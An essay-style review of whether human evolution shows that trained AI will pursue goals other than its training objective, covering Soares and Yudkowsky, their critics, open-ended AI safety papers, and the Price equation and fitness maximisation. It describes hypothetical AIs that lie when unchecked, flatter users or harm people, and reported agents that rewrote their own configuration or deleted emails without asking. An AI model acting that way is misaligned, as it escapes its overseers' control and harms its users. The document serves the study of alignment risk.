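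The human case fits this account, but Soares says he is summarising his position, not arguing for it in full. He also concedes that people have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee the problem and adjust their training. His prediction is also hard to test in advance. He does not count a system's correct answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, and he expects sceptics to remain sceptical until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

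Other writers have argued the opposite, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities do. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews both positions. He tries to reconcile them, partly by pointing to their different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

### The argument in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody could have predicted the particular mismatch. Besides sucralose, they use the example of the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch. As AI Frontiers summarizes the argument, someone who knew only the rules of natural selection would have struggled to foresee either, and an AI's wants could be just as strange. For example, an AI trained for human approval might drug people to make them look happy.

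The book illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep people chatting. In the simplest version, Mink learns exactly that goal, becomes far more intelligent than humans, and keeps them in cages where they must chat with it and act delighted. Yudkowsky and Soares call this version unrealistically simple. In a more complicated one, Mink prefers artificial chat partners and kills the real ones. In others, it prefers strings of nonsense to conversation, or likes angry partners best. All these versions could have looked like the same friendly product during training.

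Soares explained the reasoning in a 2025 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* In his example, an observer of ancient humans has two theories. One is that humans really care about reproducing. The other is that they care about other things and will invent birth control once they can. Both theories predict that ancient humans will have plenty of children and that cleverer ones will have more, so watching them reproduce successfully doesn't help the observer choose between the theories. Soares thinks the helpfulness of today's chatbots is equally uninformative about what they would do with more power.

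This is correct, but if both theories predict helpful behaviour, then helpful behaviour is no evidence of hidden goals either. The reason to expect a bad goal has to come from somewhere else, such as unusual cases in which the two theories make different predictions, or an argument that training produces one kind of goal more often than another.

### Three strengths of claim

These writers make claims of different strengths. The weakest is that misalignment is possible, because a process can select for one outcome and produce an agent that pursues another. A stronger version adds a known mechanism, in which selection acts only on behaviour and simple, easily produced proxies arise before the intended goal does. The strongest is that misalignment is to be expected in AI.

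Tooby and Cosmides described the mechanism in organisms, as did Yudkowsky in 2007. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that it could occur in machine learning and that some conditions would make it more likely. In a footnote, they called evolution an "evocative analogy" and an existence proof "to some extent", but said they did not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They also wrote that existing systems did not produce dangerous learned optimizers and that nobody knew whether future systems would.

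Soares made the strongest claim in 2022, when he wrote that alignment would "predictably" fail to generalize. He and Yudkowsky repeated it in the book. In the 2025 interview, Soares said that building superhuman AI with anything like modern methods would be "a death sentence".

The human case supports the weakest claim well if fitness counts as an objective. It also supports the mechanism, since evolutionary psychologists explain many human wants in this way, including the taste for sugar. The strongest claim needs additional premises about how AI training works, which the human case does not provide.

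### Whether the human case adds anything

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued in a 2022 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that human evolution adds little to the worry about AI misalignment. He accepted that training leaves a system's goals partly undetermined, but doubted that humans caring about things besides their genes is a further reason for concern. He suggested that it would be more worrying if they cared about nothing else. A creature that cared only about its genes would refrain from killing, for example, only as long as killing did not help spread them.

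Garfinkel used violence as an example of how a broader look at human evolution might be reassuring. On high estimates, the average human ancestor killed about 0.25 people, so violence was a real option for many of them. Those who killed at random were often killed for it or became outcasts. Most people today are strongly averse to killing and will often make large sacrifices to avoid it. But the aversion gives way when the incentives are strong enough, is nearly absent in a small minority, and weakens when the method is unlike anything in ancestral life, as with a drone strike. Garfinkel gave evolution a B− as evidence that rewarding peaceful behaviour produces peaceful creatures.

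Another participant found the example of violence only slightly reassuring, but largely agreed with him that evolution is not much evidence of anything once someone has accepted the general argument. According to that argument, training requires certain behaviour in certain situations but does not determine what a system does elsewhere. For example, training a system to answer truthfully when its makers know the answer could produce an honest system, or one that lies whenever they cannot check. The participant suggested studying language models directly, because researchers know far more about a model's training data than about the conditions in which humans evolved.

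In the Clearer Thinking interview, Soares instead treats the human case as an empirical check on a theory. The theory predicts that hill-climbing processes will produce creatures with goals other than the one being optimized for, and in the one large example they did. This answers people who doubt that the mechanism ever operates. It also counts against the hope that the simplest goal consistent with training will always be the one the trainers intended. It adds little for anyone who already accepts both points, and by itself it doesn't show how often the mechanism operates or how bad the results are when it does.

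### Whether the argument condemns all change

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) that the book's argument would apply to human descendants as well as to AI. As he reads it, the argument is that knowing how a mind was selected or trained reveals little about what it will want in other conditions, and that powerful minds with unpredictable wants will kill weaker ones. But human descendants will also change through selection and culture. If they are divided into a small group like people today and a much larger group that has changed, the same reasoning implies that the larger group will kill the smaller. Hanson argues that if this conclusion is absurd, the reasoning is also unreliable for AI.

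Hanson considers the reply that AI may change faster than descendants would. He answers that culture also changes values quickly, and that the number of events a mind lives through may matter more than the number of years. He also considers the reply that human desires are harder to reshape than an AI's, but he thinks that culture makes people quite malleable too. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares underrate cultural change because they see DNA as the main source of human values.

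A commenter under the post, apparently Yudkowsky himself, replied by comparing the problem to building engines. Most ways of banging iron together do not make a working engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will eventually ruin it, but an engineer who understands engines can make a good change. On this view, people who value joy can pass on that value by deliberately creating others who share it, and the danger is leaving the outcome to chance.

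On this reply, minds can change safely under knowledgeable direction, so the argument no longer condemns all change. The disagreement is then about how much knowledge and control AI engineers have. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers have very little, because they grow an AI by adjusting its weights and do not understand the result. That is a claim about machine learning, and the example of evolution cannot settle it. The reply also does not fully answer Hanson's point about descendants, since nobody directs most cultural change.

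Hanson also thinks that a mind's later wants can probably be predicted in part from its training, and evolutionary psychology supports him. Tooby and Cosmides built a research programme on the assumption that knowing what selection favoured tells a psychologist a good deal about human motives. Modern people want sweet food, sex, status and the safety of their children, and most of these wants make sense given the conditions their ancestors lived in. Someone who knew that people like sweet food could have guessed that they would like a calorie-free sweetener if they ever invented one. But someone who knew only the rule that fitness increases would have found it hard to guess that people would like sweet food.

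### The problem of a single case

Soares himself calls human evolution "the one real example" of intelligence being developed. How much that matters depends on the claim. Every animal with a brain is a further case for the claim that organisms carry out adaptations and do not calculate their fitness, but humans are the only case for the claim that a creature clever enough to understand what it was selected for will still not adopt it as a goal.

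One case can show that something is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often it happens. Suppose a statistician treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for how often such a creature ends up with other goals, then counts humans as one fair trial. She would estimate a two in three chance for the next creature, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 99%. Even this calculation favours the argument, because it assumes that the same rate applies to AIs. Soares grants that natural selection differs from gradient descent. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, bases the comparison on the fact that both blindly adjust inner parameters to get a required outward behaviour.

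The essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that evolution may once have been the best available evidence but no longer is. Researchers can now observe how AI systems behave on inputs unlike their training data, and even poor evidence of that kind is better than an analogy.

In the Clearer Thinking interview, Soares points to chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. When asked in the abstract what to do for someone with symptoms of psychosis, the same chatbots gave sensible advice, such as telling the person to get some sleep. He takes this as a sign that they learned a drive for something like approval alongside helpfulness. But he admits that the evidence is ambiguous, because a system trained on users' thumbs-up may have learned to flatter people because its training rewarded flattery. In that case the chatbot learned what it was trained to do and its makers chose the wrong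 measure, which is a different failure from the one the sweet tooth illustrates.

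## The view that departing from fitness was both the danger and the gain

Some researchers agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that humans pursue something other than what selection favoured, and that this is a warning about AI, but they also think that much of what is good about human life came from it. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) sets out this position. Clune had proposed AI-generating algorithms a year earlier and Lehman had co-invented novelty search, so the risks they described came partly from their own research.

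### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective (what the person running a search wants), the explicit incentives (what the program rewards) and the agent incentives (what the resulting agents pursue, also called learned goals). The ideal objective includes safety even if nobody writes it down, since a researcher who hopes to create general AI presumably hopes to do it without hurting anyone.

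In conventional training, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal objective. An engineer who wants a program to classify pictures correctly rewards it for correct classifications. The translation can still go wrong. In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever.

In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is deliberately far removed from the designer's goal. The designer guesses which conditions will produce something good, for example by having programs compete to survive in a simulated world in the hope that some become intelligent. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but does not choose the products. They expect this indirectness to make open-ended systems harder to control than conventional ones.

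A second gap, between the explicit incentives and the agents' own incentives, is the inner misalignment that Hubinger and colleagues described. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate it with hunger, and write that obesity or drug addiction now kills more people in rich countries than starvation does. The two gaps can add up. Suppose a researcher wants a helpful general intelligence and rewards survival in a simulated world where food is scarce. An agent might survive by hoarding and come to like hoarding for its own sake. Its goal would then differ from survival, which already differed from the helpfulness the researcher wanted.

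### Evolution as if it had aimed at beneficial intelligence

Clune's programme copies evolution in the hope of producing beneficial general AI, so Ecoffet and colleagues ask how well evolution did if we treat that as its ideal objective. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which seems to specify nothing about intelligence, let alone benefiting anyone. Yet evolution produced human intelligence, which engineers could not replicate.

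Humans departed from the explicit incentive, for example by using birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues think this departure is important because it lets humans "transcend" their biological imperative. Reason first spread because it helped people survive and reproduce, but people can also use it to ask where their desires came from and whether those desires are worth having, and to build institutions that serve other ends.

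They list creativity, virtue, love, justice, spiritual experience and deep intellectual engagement among the things that a society set on maximising reproduction would discard as inefficient. From this point of view, they write, "nearly everything of moral worth results from humanity transcending the explicit incentives". Alignment writers fear this kind of divergence between what a process rewards and what the agents it produces want.

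Yudkowsky had made a similar comparison in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he imagines creatures that care only about inclusive fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce. Women past childbearing age would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once their own upkeep became a net drain on resources. He calls this an obvious improvement in design, but only "from the Evolution Fairy's perspective". In *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* he marvels that a process as cruel as natural selection produced minds capable of love. He and Ecoffet's group would therefore both rather be human than be creatures that care only about fitness.

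However, the word "transcend" covers two different things. Some items on the list, such as love, did not come from reasoning. Parents' love for their children presumably spread because it kept the children alive, so it is a proxy for fitness, as the taste for sugar is. Other items, such as justice for strangers, owe more to reflection. But reflection has to start from something a person already cares about. Someone who gives up sugar does it for their health, and someone who rejects loyalty to their own tribe may do it because they care about fairness. If human reflection led to good values, this was partly because humans started with some good proxies. An AI that started with different ones could reflect just as carefully and end up with values people would hate.

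### The same escape from the designer's place

Humans are a product of evolution, but they are the designers of AI. If engineers train a system to promote human welfare, human welfare plays the role that fitness played in evolution. A system that departed from that goal as humans departed from fitness would care about people roughly as much as people care about how many descendants they have.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares makes a claim, which he admits is controversial, that if an AI's objectives included goodness in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Most people want something close to fitness, such as children and healthy relatives, but they also want careers, comfort and free time. An AI that cared about people to that degree might stop looking after them when it wanted their land for something else.

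A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* makes the same point about niceness. Humans stayed nice as they grew more capable, which is great for humans who like niceness but looks like value drift from the standpoint of evolution.

Ecoffet and colleagues can reply that they do not suggest an AI should escape from human welfare. In an open-ended search, the agent escapes the explicit incentive, which the designer never valued for its own sake. An agent that had learned only to survive and copy itself would be dangerous if it kept doing only that. Leaving the explicit incentive behind could therefore be an improvement, provided that the agent moved towards the ideal objective.

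The case study does not explain why departing from an objective would turn out well. Evolution had no ideal objective, so Ecoffet and colleagues, who are themselves products of evolution, supplied one afterwards. Suppose another process selected machines for sorting scrap metal and happened to produce one that valued paperclips above all else. Looking back, this machine would conclude that nearly everything of worth came from going beyond sorting scrap. Creatures will usually approve of the process that gave them their values, so their approval is only weak evidence that such processes turn out well. It is still some evidence, since people do sometimes judge parts of their own nature to be bad.

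Ecoffet and colleagues grant that the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of ability can go with almost any goal, has "relatively strong philosophical support". They suggest that whether an evolved AI would respect people may depend partly on moral realism, the view that ethical rules can be objective truths. If moral realism is correct, capable agents may be more likely to reason their way to the same moral judgments. Even then, an agent could know the truth and not act on it. They describe the paperclip-maximiser, a standard AI safety example of a powerful system with a trivial goal, as able to understand that its goal is trivial.

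The outcome might also be reliable without moral realism, if evolution tends to produce creatures with values like those of humans. Ecoffet and colleagues found that the evidence on whether evolution is repeatable is too mixed to support a conclusion. *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned successor AI*, a LessWrong post, proposes a plan based on the possibility that evolution has this tendency, but its author gives the plan less than a 20% chance of being a good idea.

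The record of evolution so far cannot settle this either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that anyone who examines the record must live where evolution produced intelligent observers, so they would see this success even if it were extremely rare. He adds that even if intelligent life had been nearly certain to arise, this would be no strong reason to expect the good trend to continue.

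### Whose standpoint counts

Calling an agent misaligned means comparing its goals with what someone or something else wanted or rewarded. Natural selection has no wishes, so people let nobody down when they took up contraception. An AI can badly let down its designers and everyone else who has to live with it. So people can reasonably be glad that they departed from fitness and still not want an AI to depart from what they want. They are judging both cases by human values.

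Whether human values should decide the matter is a further question. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, find it "far from obvious" that engineers should align AI with human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if AI systems come to merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both creating dangerous ones and mistreating harmless ones. On their argument, the AI systems' interests count too, just as humans count their own interests when they judge evolution.

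An AI that shares few of its makers' goals might still be a worthy successor. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* summarises a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who considers simulated civilisations as candidates but concludes that an aligned AI is still preferable. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an Effective Altruism Forum writer suspects that people dismiss such successors because they picture a paperclip-maximiser. The evidence is a Twitter poll, which can help explain why people dismiss them but not show whether they are right to. A person who calls a successor worthy is judging it by a human standard, so the hope is that the AI departs from its training but not from everything people care about.

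### Steering an open-ended search

Ecoffet and colleagues treat this as a conflict between creativity and control. They compare two societies trying to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, so discoveries come quickly, possibly including new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and who they can share it with, which is safer but may prevent the invention. They don't claim to know how much control a designer should impose.

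Their evidence from nature is also mixed. Breeders made dogs out of wolves and have produced tame foxes, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. In both cases, though, the breeders were much cleverer than the animals. Other interventions went badly. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecosystem without reducing the problem they were meant to solve.

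Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations but propose experiments on systems too weak to do harm. One would run an open-ended program for a while, copy it, let each copy continue with different random numbers, and measure how far the copies diverge. If they developed similarly, designers could hope to predict how a stronger system would develop. Another would use novelty search to find as many robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall. Avoiding bad behaviours entirely is harder than rejecting them after they appear, but it matters when a single trial could be catastrophic.

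### The case for doing the safety work first

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes and colleagues briefly warned that the dangers grow when an open-ended system acts in the world, and hoped to adapt existing methods for safe exploration. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) made a stronger demand in the title of their position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They are mainly concerned with agents that are built on large language models and keep learning, rewrite their own instructions or invent their own tasks.

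Sheth and colleagues argue that alignment has to mean something different for open-ended systems. The usual account, whether the worry is a badly chosen measure or inner misalignment, assumes a fixed objective to compare the system with. Open-ended systems have none, so they say researchers have to ask how the whole process encodes, amplifies and changes values. Designers may build the wrong preferences into the process, and the agents may still develop drives of their own.

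Their analogy for those drives is again evolution, which "optimizes inclusive fitness" while humans pursue proxies such as sugar. This fits awkwardly with the claim that open-ended systems lack a fixed objective, since evolution is the model for such systems. The terms Ecoffet and colleagues use avoid this difficulty, because an open-ended process can have a constant explicit incentive, such as survival, even though no one has specified a final product. Alignment would then mean that the products serve the designer's ideal objective, so checking whether they follow the explicit incentive would not show whether they are aligned.

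The other difficulty is that a safety check can expire. Sheth and colleagues imagine an observer who inspects a system at time t and gives each output a score L for how far it departs from human values. The observer certifies an output if the expected score is no higher than some limit ε. Certification fails if, for some times t < t′ < t*,

expected L(Mₜ, Aₜ′) ≤ ε, but expected L(Mₜ, Aₜ*) > ε

where Mₜ is what the observer knew at time t, and Aₜ′ and Aₜ* are an earlier and a later output. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the inspection takes place in January. If February's output would score 0.04 and December's 0.3, a certificate based on outputs like February's gives no protection in December.

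The formula defines a failure but does not show that it is likely, and Sheth and colleagues note that the failure does not follow from open-endedness alone. The formula also misses the worse case of a December output whose harm nobody could have recognised in January, because both scores use what the observer knew in January.

Sheth and colleagues take their real examples from OpenClaw, a software agent that people run on their own accounts. One such agent reportedly scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and its user noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. Another deleted a user's emails after its software, short of working memory, had discarded an instruction to ask first. They call such cases precursors, which is fair for the first. The second agent lost a safety instruction while pursuing the same task, so its case is little evidence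 about values that evolve.

They also propose that speed, novelty and safety form an impossible triangle, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They illustrate this but do not prove it. Some of their own remedies would weaken the trade-off, such as using monitors that need little compute to check every output and pass suspicious ones to better monitors. If those monitors improved, a system could become safer without becoming slower or less inventive. It is more plausible that the trade-off holds at any given level of safety technology, and that is enough to support spending on the technology early.

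Sheth and colleagues answer several objections. One is that groups of agents may learn to cooperate without outside rules. They reply that cooperation in controlled settings may not last in long, loosely constrained runs. This reply also bears on the hope of Stanley and colleagues that good values might evolve in the right artificial world. Sheth and colleagues agree with others that open-ended methods can make AI safer by finding its weaknesses, but say that the mechanisms behind these discoveries can also produce failures that are harder to predict. Some critics think that safety rules will either fail or stifle the field. Sheth and colleagues answer that early analysis could prevent both harm and a later overreaction by regulators.

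They are less clear about whether deployment or development should wait. The title puts safety before deployment, but in stating their position they call for action "before further development", and in replying to critics they say they do not want broad limits on development. A laboratory could put safety before deployment by keeping its systems in-house, though a system that improves itself may become dangerous there.

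### Clune's reasons for building it anyway

When Clune explained in 2026 why he had co-founded Recursive, he cited his 2020 paper with Ecoffet and Lehman as evidence that he took the dangers seriously. He wrote that he had lost sleep over them. He went ahead because he thinks that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks, that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, and that open-ended methods can help make AI safe.

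For his last reason, Clune points to Rainbow Teaming, which automatically generates varied prompts that make a language model misbehave, so that engineers can correct the weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues cite the same work and want more of it. They also suggest that the overseers of an open-ended system might themselves be open-ended. But the next version of a system may fail in new ways, so testing today's model doesn't show that the next one will be safe. Clune would have to argue that the testing improves as fast as the system does. He says that Recursive will "continue to develop such technology", but gives no reason to expect it to keep up.

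He writes that superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance and let people prosper without destroying ecosystems. These benefits depend on the AI still working for people. An AI that had transcended its incentives, as humans have in the 2020 paper's account, might not try to cure leukaemia. The essay doesn't estimate how likely that is. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which Clune co-wrote about the self-rewriting coding agent, more cautiously described the eventual impact of such systems as "deeply uncertain", with good arguments for both tremendous good and tremendous harm.

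Sheth and colleagues do not discuss whether self-improving AI is inevitable. If it is, their view has a serious problem, because if careful laboratories wait while careless ones go ahead, the result may be worse than if nobody waits. But even if self-improving AI is inevitable, Clune's conclusion also requires that his joining in make the result safer by enough to outweigh its arriving sooner. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS* (2026) describes plans for infrastructure for large-scale automated AI research, which is likely to speed up development.

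People in the industry also disagree about whether the present course can change. Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported in September that several AI executives had joined a call to slow down. In November, Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) announced a public statement against one of the leading companies. The people behind the call and the statement think a slowdown could happen, though neither shows that it will.

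Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, call self-improvement "fraught with danger" and propose training AI to do research with people instead. They think this is both safer and easier to achieve. If it is easier, researchers who want the benefits soon need not choose full automation.

Clune and Sheth's group disagree most directly about when to address the risks. Sheth and colleagues want this done in advance, because an open-ended system will keep changing after people check it. Clune promises to prioritise safety "as we proceed" and to expand the effort "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. That policy depends on noticing in time that more effort is needed, and he does not name a result that would make Recursive stop.

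## Whether evolution has an objective

Whether evolution has an objective depends partly on whether natural selection maximises anything, which biologists have disputed since the 1930s. Paternotte (2020) distinguishes the question of whether selection itself tends to maximise something from the question of whether it produces individuals that act as if they were maximising something. Selection can produce such individuals without itself tending to maximise anything, and vice versa.

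### The Price equation

Much of the debate relies on an equation published in 1970 by George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a parent's value for the trait, such as the depth of a finch's beak, and Δz̄ is the change in the average of z. A parent leaves w offspring, and w̄ is the average of w over all parents. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if parents with a larger z tend to leave more offspring. Dividing it by w̄ gives the part of Δz̄ due to selection.

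The other term, E(wΔz), covers transmission, or how the trait changes from parent to offspring. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its own offspring. E(wΔz) averages this difference over all parents, with w giving more weight to those with more offspring.

The finches of Daphne Major illustrate both terms. If all the survivors of the drought bred equally well, selection raised the average beak depth by 0.7 mm and transmission lowered it by 0.2 mm, because the chicks inherited only part of their parents' advantage.

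The derivation is short. The offspring's average is the average of z + Δz over the parents, weighted by how many offspring each one left, or E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the parents' own average z̄ leaves

(E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

and E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the definition of the covariance. None of these steps assumes anything about biology, so the equation is always true and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to the footballer's joke that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. The biologist Andy Gardner answers in *Price's equation made clear* (2020) that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to be told.

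The equation contains no aim, although the joke makes fitness sound like the aim of a game. The equation holds whether a trait is spreading or disappearing and whether the population is growing or dying out. In Gardner's version, a parent's fitness is its contribution relative to the average parent's, so mean fitness is always one and evolution cannot increase it.

### How selection can lower the average

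Selection can reduce a population's average fitness, even when fitness is the number of offspring. The standard example is the hawk-dove game, which grew out of work by Price and the biologist John Maynard Smith.

Animals of one species compete in pairs for something, such as a nest site, that gives the winner V = 2 extra offspring. Some are "hawks", which fight until they win or are injured, and an injury means C = 4 fewer offspring. Others are "doves", which threaten but retreat if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning or being injured, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the nest site, so each averages 1.

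| Strategy | Average payoff against a hawk | Average payoff against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

In a population of doves, every animal gets an average payoff of 1. A lone hawk among them gets 2, so hawks spread. When hawks make up a share p of the population, a hawk averages 2 − 3p and a dove averages 1 − p. These payoffs are equal when p is one half, where both strategies average 0.5. Selection alone, without bad luck or harmful mutations, has therefore halved the average payoff.

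The population's average is 1 − 2p², so it falls as the share of hawks rises. In a population of all hawks, the average is −1, doves do better than hawks, and selection raises the average until half the animals are doves. Selection also leads a population of mostly doves to that mixture, but lowers the average on the way.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930, the British geneticist Ronald Fisher published a result that seems to contradict this, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, he thought it comparable to the second law of thermodynamics. Under the theorem, the increase in mean fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much individuals differ in the part of their fitness that they pass on. A variance cannot be negative,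 so selection can never lower mean fitness in this sense.

In *The purpose of adaptation* (2017), Gardner describes how biologists took Fisher's fundamental theorem to cover the total change in fitness. They first accepted it uncritically, then largely gave up on it when simple models showed mean fitness falling. In 1972, Price worked out that Fisher had meant only part of the change. Fisher attributed the rest to what he called deterioration of the environment, which includes changes in the other members of the population.

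The hawk-dove game shows how the two parts fit together. Suppose each animal's number of offspring is one plus its payoff, young animals copy their parent's strategy, and 10% of the population are hawks. Hawks then have a fitness of 2.7 and doves 1.9, for an average of 1.98. Hawks make up 0.1 × 2.7/1.98, or 13.6%, of the next generation.

If hawks and doves kept their old fitnesses, the new mixture would average 2.009. That is an increase of 0.029, which is exactly what the theorem gives (a variance of 0.0576 divided by the mean of 1.98). But everyone now meets more hawks. The fitness of hawks drops to 2.59 and that of doves to 1.86, which lowers the average by 0.046. The net result is a fall of 0.017. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* writes the same split in general form:

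Δw̄ = b·Δp + p′·Δb

Here b is each gene's effect on fitness, and p and p′ are the gene's frequencies before and after. Fisher's theorem concerns the first product, in which the frequencies change but the effects stay fixed.

Most mathematical population geneticists now accept that the theorem is true but doubt that it has any biological significance. Gardner thinks it matters because it isolates the effect of selection. In his example, selfish individuals do better than their neighbours, so selfishness spreads and everyone ends up worse off. Anyone who expected the population's fitness to rise would have predicted the opposite, but the idea that individuals are built to maximise their own fitness predicts the change correctly. In his view, the models refuted the old belief that adaptation works for the good of the species, not this idea about individuals.

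Even on Gardner's reading, the theorem does not make fitness an objective like the error of a neural network. Alan Grafen, an Oxford biologist who defends the idea of fitness maximisation, points out in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (2002) that the genes' effects on fitness can change every generation. The quantity that rises in one generation may therefore differ from the quantity that rises in the next, and the theorem does not guarantee that any quantity rises for more than one generation. An engineer can measure a network's error on the same data before and after training and check that it has gone down.

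In a passage quoted in *Host–parasite coevolution*, Fisher supposed that the environment gets worse about as fast as selection improves organisms, so the general level of adaptation stays nearly constant. He thought evolution in other species was probably a more important cause of this worsening than changes in climate.

### Organisms as if they were maximising

Biologists who study animal behaviour often begin by asking what an animal would do if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The method works well in practice. Gardner adds that when the prediction is clearly wrong, the biologists have usually misunderstood something about how the animal lives. Grafen wanted to prove that the method is justified.

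Grafen's proof links equations for how gene frequencies change to a model from economics, in which an agent chooses the best available action with limited information. He builds the equations by adding to the Price equation a rule for how an organism's traits and luck determine its number of successful gametes. He shows that every population model in a certain class has a matching decision problem, and that fitness in the population model is what the agent maximises in the decision problem. The proof requires that all individuals face the same problems and chances, so that no gene is associated with favourable surroundings.

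The Price equation alone does not identify what selection makes animals look designed to maximise, because it includes how many offspring each animal left but not who was responsible for them. An animal may have some of its offspring because its siblings helped, and it does not control their behaviour. Inclusive fitness solves this by leaving out what others did for the animal. As Gardner notes, an animal has full control over its inclusive fitness, so selection can make the animal look designed to maximise it.

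Grafen argues in *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory* that population geneticists who say selection maximises nothing have misunderstood what biologists mean by maximisation. But his 2002 proof leaves out social behaviour and frequency dependence, where a trait's fitness depends on how common it is, so it does not cover the hawk-dove game. Grafen later extended the work to interactions between relatives, but still without frequency dependence.

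Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, tries to sort out the dispute in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. He distinguishes between claims about the mean fitness of a population and claims about individuals, and between where selection stops and which way it pushes. This gives four different claims, and Birch argues in *Fitness Maximization* (2017) that none of them implies any of the others. The hawk-dove game fits some of them and not others:

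| What selection might maximise | Selection stops where this is highest | Selection pushes towards this |
|---|---|---|
| The population's mean fitness | No: it stops at a payoff of 0.5, and the highest is 1 | No, as long as fewer than half are hawks |
| Each animal's fitness, given what the others do | Yes: at half hawks, no animal would gain by switching | Yes: the share of hawks always moves towards half |

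The claims about individuals do not always hold either, and sickle-cell anaemia is the best-known counterexample. People who inherit one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection from malaria, while those with two copies have a serious blood disease. Where malaria is common, selection keeps the gene in the population, but on average a quarter of the children of two carriers inherit two copies and another quarter inherit none. The population is stable, yet many people in it do not have the fittest available genotype.

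Grafen's side has an answer to this, which Birch takes from the biologist Peter Hammerstein, who compares an evolving population to a streetcar. The streetcar may make temporary stops that depend on genetic details, but it stops for good only when no new mutation can do better. A mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would start it moving again. On this view, the principle holds in the very long run, but a population may spend most of its history at temporary stops.

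Birch concludes that neither Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's proofs establish a biologically meaningful maximisation principle. He recommends looking for principles that hold under certain conditions, then showing that those conditions were met when a particular trait evolved. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, doubts even that any quantity closely related to fitness is maximised under frequency dependence. Samir Okasha, another philosopher of biology, questions how useful Grafen's proofs are to biologists in the field. Selection can act only on variants that exist, so whether an animal looks well designed also depends on which variants have arisen, and this can't be determined from a theorem about selection.

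For the comparison with AI, Grafen's result is more useful as a claim about organisms than about evolution. An animal can look designed to leave descendants in the conditions under which its traits evolved, even if evolution has not improved anything overall and the animal does not want descendants.

### Reproduction as a minimal criterion

Open-endedness researchers Lehman and Stanley deny that fitness is an objective because they see reproduction as a minimal criterion, a threshold that every species alive today meets. In their account, evolution has kept finding new ways to meet it.

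In 2010 they tested the idea by adding such a threshold to novelty search. A robot that failed to meet the threshold got no credit for novelty, however unusual its behaviour. In two maze experiments, this version found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or a search that rewarded progress. Robots that passed the threshold still competed on novelty, so the method combined a minimum requirement with competition.

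Lisa Soros and Stanley took the idea further in 2014 with Chromaria, a simulated world of creatures with coloured bodies. To reproduce, a creature has to settle somewhere that matches its own colours closely enough. Its body then becomes part of the ground, and later creatures can match themselves to it. Soros and Stanley proposed that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion that is not trivially easy, and that new creatures must create new ways of meeting it. They also proposed that creatures must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and that their size and complexity must in principle have no limit.

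In 2017 Jonathan Brant and Stanley also removed the novelty score. Their method, minimal criterion coevolution, evolves mazes together with the robots that navigate them. A robot may reproduce if it can solve at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one robot can solve it. A single run produced many different, increasingly complex mazes and robots that could solve them. This is better evidence for Lehman and Stanley's proposal than the 2010 experiments, because nothing in the program rewarded being better or more unusual than others. But the mazes are a very limited environment, and the result does not show that nature works this way.

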